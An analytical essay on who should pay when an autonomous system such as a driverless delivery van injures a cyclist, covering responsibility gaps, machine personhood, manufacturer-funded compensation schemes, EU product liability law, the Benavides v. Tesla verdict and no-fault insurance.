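Chinen concludes in the 2016 article that the responsibility gap is likely to persist because he expects beliefs about individual responsibility to change little. The psychologist Bertram Malle, whom Chinen had cited in 2014, somewhat supports this expectation. Malle reports that people are fairly comfortable blaming groups but much less comfortable blaming individuals for being members of them.

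If people won't accept blame for what a machine does, Chinen expects them to try to build machines that do less harm. The simplest step is to program a car to obey traffic law. This has limits, because law can't always be reduced to rules, and courts often decide afterward whether an act was lawful. Designers would then try to give machines general ethical principles and let them learn from particular situations, as Wallach and Allen recommend.

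Some would also design machines to respond to penalties. J. Storrs Hall imagines a robot that values only money and can pick up either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It takes the ten, but if its owner threatens a $6 fine for doing so, the ten is worth only $4 and the robot takes the five. Asaro objects that this covers only the deterrence of one robot and omits other purposes of punishment, such as retribution and reform.

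Besides better design, Chinen expects growing pressure to grant machines legal personhood, the capacity to hold legal rights and duties, which ships and corporations already have. An injured person could then sue the machine, and no human would have to accept blame by association. He also thinks machines with good social behavior, which people already tend to treat as human, will strengthen calls to regard machines as moral agents. He finds it ironic that an aversion to sharing another's responsibility could lead people to create machines so much like themselves.

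Personhood for machines would not settle who pays because, as Chinen points out, the money must come from some human or group unless machines can earn and keep their own income. If the cyclist won a judgment against the van itself, the $9 million would come from a fund or an insurance policy that A or the van's owner had paid for. Chinen suggests that when a corporation pays, it may be appropriate for shareholders to bear the cost through lower dividends, since they benefit from the machine. But this is the argument from shared benefits, which he found unsatisfactory earlier in the article.

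Part of his prediction has come true, at least among scholars. In *Robots from Venus, Robots from Mars* (2026), Imogen Rivers argues that the law should treat lethal autonomous weapons as persons with a legal duty not to direct attacks against civilians, because they act as quasi-employees of a military enterprise. The proposal covers narrow AI that presumably feels nothing, so it does not depend on machines becoming humanlike first. Such a weapon would have no wages or savings, so the military that deployed it would presumably pay any compensation.

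Christian List is more hopeful than Chinen about treating machines as responsible. Chinen compares machines to groups because neither can feel a sanction, while List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), compares them because both can pursue goals and act on their own. He describes organized groups as a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics. Using a version of Pettit's conditions for being fit to be held responsible, he thinks companies can meet them with the help of ethics committees and compliance departments. He wrote that early AI systems did not come close to meeting them, but he sees no reason in principle why a machine could not.

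List agrees with Held that a group's responsibility does not automatically pass to its members. People answer for what a company or machine does only to the extent that they carried out the act, authorized it or designed the system, which can leave a responsibility gap. He would therefore have regulators permit an autonomous system in high-stakes settings only if the system is itself fit to be held responsible or a legal representative has taken on full responsibility for it, backed if necessary by assets or insurance. For the van, that representative would probably be A. A would still be responsible by association, since it would answer for a decision it did not make. But Watson thinks fairness requires a reasonable opportunity to escape sanctions, and A would have had one, because it would have agreed to the responsibility beforehand and could have avoided it by keeping the van off the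 road.

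## Whether making the company pay closes the gap

If A has agreed to answer for the van, the cyclist collects $9 million and nobody needs to find a careless engineer. At the close of the 2016 article, Chinen partly agrees that this solves the problem. He discusses Wallach's example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart soon after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. The investigation showed how hard it is to tell who or what is to blame when a complex machine made by complex organizations fails. But Chinen adds that this difficulty becomes pressing only if society wants to go beyond the corporations that made the parts and software and hold individual designers, engineers and the chain of command that ordered the launch responsible.

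This is a large concession, because most injured people want someone to pay their bills, and a court can order a company to do so without deciding who inside it did what. Chinen even suggests that Asaro's demand amounts to asking how well law handles complex systems now, with or without machines. He reports mixed evidence on whether tort law improves safety. Gary Schwartz, who reviewed studies of many industries in 1994, found persuasive evidence that it does something significant. Paul Rubin mostly credits consumers who want safer products, and thinks tort law may even add to risk by making drugs and medical treatment more expensive.

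A court can order a company to pay compensation without looking inside it, but preventing another accident usually requires knowing what happened there. The night before Challenger launched, engineers at the firm that made the booster rockets advised against it because of the cold, and their managers overruled them. A victim's family could have been compensated even if this had never come out, but nobody could have fixed the way the launch decision was made without knowing it.

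### A fund paid for by manufacturers

Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin (2019), in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility*, work out in detail a scheme in which responsibility stops at the company. Under what they call manufacturer enterprise responsibility, a national fund paid for by manufacturers would replace most lawsuits over injuries from highly automated vehicles. The scheme would start once such vehicles made up a quarter of vehicles registered in the United States. An injured passenger, pedestrian or cyclist would need to show only that the injury arose out of the vehicle's operation, whether or not the vehicle had a defect.

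The fund would pay all medical expenses, up to $1 million for lost wages, and up to $500,000 for specified permanent or long-term injuries. Suppose the van cyclist's losses include $6 million for care and $3 million for lost earnings. The fund would then pay $7 million, plus at most $500,000 for the lasting injury. The cyclist would be at least $1.5 million worse off than after a completely successful lawsuit, but much better off than after a lawsuit that failed because no expert could find a defect.

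Abraham and Rabin choose the manufacturer because it designs or buys the driving system, while the owner and passengers have no control over how the vehicle drives. They also want it to pay for accidents that nobody yet knows how to prevent. For example, if two automated vehicles collide because the radio link in one of them failed, the maker of the other would still be responsible for injuries to that vehicle's passengers, even though its link worked properly. Paying gives that maker a reason to look for ways to protect passengers when another vehicle's link fails. Abraham and Rabin defend this very pure form of associational responsibility entirely by what it would encourage companies to do.

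Abraham and Rabin would leave suppliers such as B and C out of the fund and also protect them from ordinary lawsuits, whereas Vladeck wanted to include suppliers in his common enterprise. They think he worries too much about how hard it is to tell whether the manufacturer or a supplier caused an accident. In their view, a manufacturer can estimate the probabilities in advance and negotiate a contract with a lower price for the parts or a promise to share the costs.

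Agreeing on the shares by contract beforehand seems better than asking a court to set them afterward, because C could refuse a contract that might bankrupt it. But the shares would then depend on bargaining power. If B is the only firm selling good driving software, it can refuse to share any costs, and A will pay for B's errors as well as its own.

Abraham and Rabin's scheme is also stricter than one Mark Geistfeld proposed for the years before automated vehicles become normal. He would protect a manufacturer from claims of defective design if its vehicle tested at least twice as safe as conventional ones and the manufacturer had warned consumers of the remaining risks. Abraham and Rabin reply that this test is too easy for vehicles that people expect to prevent 80 to 90% of accidents. They point out that a chainsaw's trigger guard can be badly designed even if the saw is twice as safe as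 one with no guard.

Ryan Calo, in *Commuting to Mars*, a reply to Abraham and Rabin's article, finds their scheme sensible for the way people use cars now but doubts that this will last. He expects manufacturers or cities to own fleets, while Abraham and Rabin often assume that individuals will own and insure their vehicles. He notes that workers' compensation, the apparent model for the fund, varies by state, and he would rather let states and courts experiment than have Congress set one national rule. He also asks why vehicles should get such a fund when drones and surgical robots, whose designs can be just as hard for a court to assess, would not.

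Calo's first point affects the details more than the principle. If one company builds, owns and runs the vehicles, it is even clearer whom the cyclist should sue. His question about other robots is harder for Abraham and Rabin to answer. Car crashes are frequent and fairly similar, which makes it possible to set benefits and collect contributions in advance. A fund for every harm that a learning machine might do could not rely on that frequency or similarity.

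### What current law does

The European Union has partly done this without a fund. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive, which is newer than Chinen's article on machines, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A court deciding whether a product was defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. If several firms are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover the whole amount from any of them. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date.

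The cyclist's claim would still depend on a defect, which Abraham and Rabin's scheme does not require. A court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the cyclist shows that one is likely. A would then be liable, and so would B or C if its component was defective and had caused the defect in the van. But a manufacturer can generally defend itself by showing that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A would surely try this defense for a van that had been adjusting itself to one route for months. The directive therefore narrows the gap, but manufacturers may still escape liability for the sort of unpredictable error that interested Matthias.

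American courts have already divided responsibility between a company and a human driver. In 2019 a Tesla using the Autopilot driver-assistance system ran through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver was reaching for a dropped phone. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at about $129 million, with Tesla responsible for about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026.

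This verdict came after Chinen made his concession about Challenger, but it supports him, because the jury could blame Tesla as a single defendant without naming a guilty engineer. The verdict also shows how much current law relies on finding fault. The jury had a distracted driver to blame and thought the company had also done something wrong. The van had no driver, and investigators found that all three firms had done their work properly, so a jury would have no fault to divide.

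### Philosophers who deny the gap

Some philosophers think there may be no gap to close. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, agrees with Matthias and Sparrow that people often cannot control what an autonomous machine decides, but argues that they can be responsible without this control. Its example is a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. The driver could not control the car during the seizure, but knew that one was possible, weighed the risk and chose to drive. According to the chapter, that is enough to make the driver responsible, although punishment need not follow.

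The chapter applies the same reasoning to a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon and to the occupant of a self-driving car. Neither can know when an accident will happen, but both should know that the machine might kill a civilian or hit a cyclist. This is close to Thompson's view that foreseeing the kind of mistake is enough. The chapter accepts that a gap may still exist when people could not have foreseen the consequences.

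The example is an imperfect match for the van, because a driver with epilepsy adds a risk to the road, whereas a self-driving van may replace a human driver who would have hit more people. If knowingly taking any risk made people responsible for the result, careful motorists would be to blame for their unavoidable crashes, since all motorists know that crashes happen. The epileptic driver seems blameworthy because the risk was probably too high to take. Whether A's risk was too high depends on how safe the van was compared with its alternatives, not just on whether A foresaw the risk.

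The chapter also treats the user as the most obvious culprit, which in the van case would be the delivery company. Abraham and Rabin would instead make the manufacturer pay, because users have so little control. Both may be right that somebody should be held responsible, but a cyclist deciding whom to sue also needs to know which party is liable.

Patrick Hew, whom Chinen discusses, denies that the gap exists for another reason. A mousetrap senses a mouse and acts without human help, yet nobody blames the trap, because people supplied the rules it works by. Hew thinks the same is true of any machine that foreseeable technology could produce, so blame and praise go to the people who supplied its rules, even if the machine is ten generations removed from the one its manufacturer built. Chinen calls this argument in a sense unanswerable, because it resembles the old claim that nobody acts freely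 if something outside them determined what they would do. He responds with Matthias's example of a Mars rover that learns from the ground it crosses and then falls into a hole. The rover's decision depended partly on facts it collected after landing, which no programmer had given it.

In AI and Faith's 2022 interview *On Autonomous Vehicles, AI Bias, and Law*, Chinen took a practical position between these views. He said that as long as there is a valid argument that a company controlled its AI system, it is fairly easy to assign responsibility to the company. As systems become more sophisticated and that control fades, he thought the law might turn to strict liability, as it does for wild animals. A tiger's owner has to pay when it mauls a visitor, however good the cage was, because of the owner's relationship to the animal.

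This comparison fits a company that runs its own AI system better than it fits the van. The delivery company owns the van, but A, B and C made it what it is, and a tiger has no such makers. The law is also strict about tigers because they are unusually dangerous, and even Vladeck, who wants strict liability for driverless cars, expects those cars to be safer than ordinary ones. Still, the comparison shows that the law has long been willing to make blameless people pay for harm done by something they brought among their neighbors and could not fully control.

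### Duties before anyone is hurt

Much of the difficulty comes from asking who is responsible only after the accident. In *AI, business, and international human rights*, Chinen (2024) looks at what companies should do beforehand. He starts from the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. They are not legally binding, but Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM, Meta and Microsoft all cite them in their policies. Under the principles, companies should investigate how their business might harm people's rights, act on what they find, and help put right any harm they cause or contribute to. They should also try to prevent or reduce harm directly linked to their products through a business partner, even if they did not contribute to it.

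Chinen describes how Europe was turning these principles into law in early 2024. The draft directive on corporate sustainability due diligence would have required a large company to ask its direct partners to promise to follow its code of conduct and to seek similar promises from their own partners. In extreme cases, the company might have had to end the relationship. Companies that failed in these duties would have faced penalties and civil lawsuits. The EU adopted a version of the directive later that year but has since narrowed it considerably. In Chinen's account, the EU's AI Act had a related but more limited requirement. Before using certain high-risk systems, such as those that assess a person's creditworthiness, an organization would have to describe whom the system might harm, how people would oversee it, and how the organization would respond if something went wrong.

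These duties partly avoid Chinen's older problem. If A had to check how B's software handled C's sensors at dusk and did not, A would be at fault for its own omission, so nobody would need to hold it responsible by association. The duties also make the company examine itself and its supply chain, which a court awarding damages need not do. In the interview, Chinen recommended something similar for biased AI systems. A company that knows its system is flawed should have people check the results, beginning with overall patterns, because a bias may not show in any one decision.

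These duties would not close the responsibility gap, and he does not claim that they would. In the van case, A could have carried out every check the law required and still missed the fault. The duties would reduce such accidents and make it easier to recognize the ones for which someone was to blame. When no one is to blame, the choice is still between leaving the loss with the victim and making a blameless party pay.

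### Payment without blame

Under no-fault insurance, a public or private scheme pays the injured person without determining who was responsible, and everyone who contributes shares the cost. Chinen sees the appeal of moving attention from the wrongdoer to the person who needs help, and of pooling the risk without any contributor being accused of wrongdoing. He cites a 1987 study that found lower premiums for drivers under no-fault car insurance.

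Making the company pay also means spending less on lawyers. Abraham and Rabin cite a 1986 RAND study in which people injured in car accidents received only 52% of what the system spent on their cases. A 1991 RAND study estimated that a true no-fault system would reduce these overheads from 33% to 26%. That is a useful saving, though smaller than people might expect from the first figure.

Chinen's main objection is the one he made to Pasternak, that an injury does not by itself explain why people who did not cause it should pay. He considers Peter Singer's argument that anyone who can help another person without harm to themselves has a duty to do so. He finds it persuasive but open to dispute, and people who accept it would still have to decide how to share the cost fairly.

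This objection is strongest against a scheme that charges the general public. Abraham and Rabin's fund collects from the companies that put the vehicles on the road, and their customers pay through higher prices.

He also raises moral hazard, the tendency of people with insurance to take more risks. If taxpayers covered the cyclist's injuries, A would save nothing by testing its vans for longer at dusk. Abraham and Rabin want the manufacturer to bear the cost so that it has a financial reason to prevent injuries, but a shared fund can weaken that incentive. If A makes 10% of the vehicles and the fund charges companies according to sales alone, A will pay only $750,000 of a $7.5 million claim, and its competitors will pay the rest. To keep the incentive, the fund would have to charge companies more when their vehicles hurt more people.

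Chinen's last worry is that a no-fault system would take away the benefit victims get from someone being held responsible. His evidence is weak. He relies partly on a 2014 survey by Jason Thompson and colleagues of 934 road-trauma survivors in a no-fault system. But his summary compares survivors who thought others were responsible with survivors who "attribute responsibility to others". These are the same group, so his argument can't rest on that comparison. He contrasts the survey with a 2005 study by Michael Fitzharris and colleagues, which found that people who felt responsible for a crash were more likely to be depressed than those who thought the responsibility was shared. Chinen admits it is unclear whether survivors would have done better if the people they blamed had suffered some consequence. He would need evidence that they would have to show that payment without blame leaves victims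 worse off.

Another study Chinen mentions suggests a different risk. Peter Danielson asked people about a runaway train that will kill five people unless it turns onto another track, where it will kill one. When a robot was driving the train, a surprising number of respondents blamed the victims for being on the track, which nobody did when a human was driving. Danielson acknowledges problems with the method, and answers about an imaginary train may not carry over to real accidents. Still, people who look for someone to blame and find only a machine may blame the victim.

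*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* treats the absence of blame as less of a problem. One purpose of holding people responsible is to prevent the harm from happening again, and a programmer may achieve that by correcting the software, without anyone being punished. Another purpose is to affirm that the victim matters, which the chapter argues can be done in other ways, such as through a funeral.

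A public account of what went wrong and an apology from A would probably do more for a cyclist who survived than a funeral would. A could give both without admitting that any of its engineers had been careless. Companies that expect a lawsuit are often reluctant to give either, so a no-fault scheme might make both easier to get.

Abraham and Rabin keep a role for blame. They would let victims keep any right state law gives them to sue for punitive damages, because some companies behave so badly that the cost of compensation has clearly not been enough to make them careful. The jury in *Benavides* seems to have felt something similar, since its punitive award was almost five times Tesla's share of the compensation. The cyclist could not expect punitive damages from A, B or C, because none of them did anything that deserves punishment.
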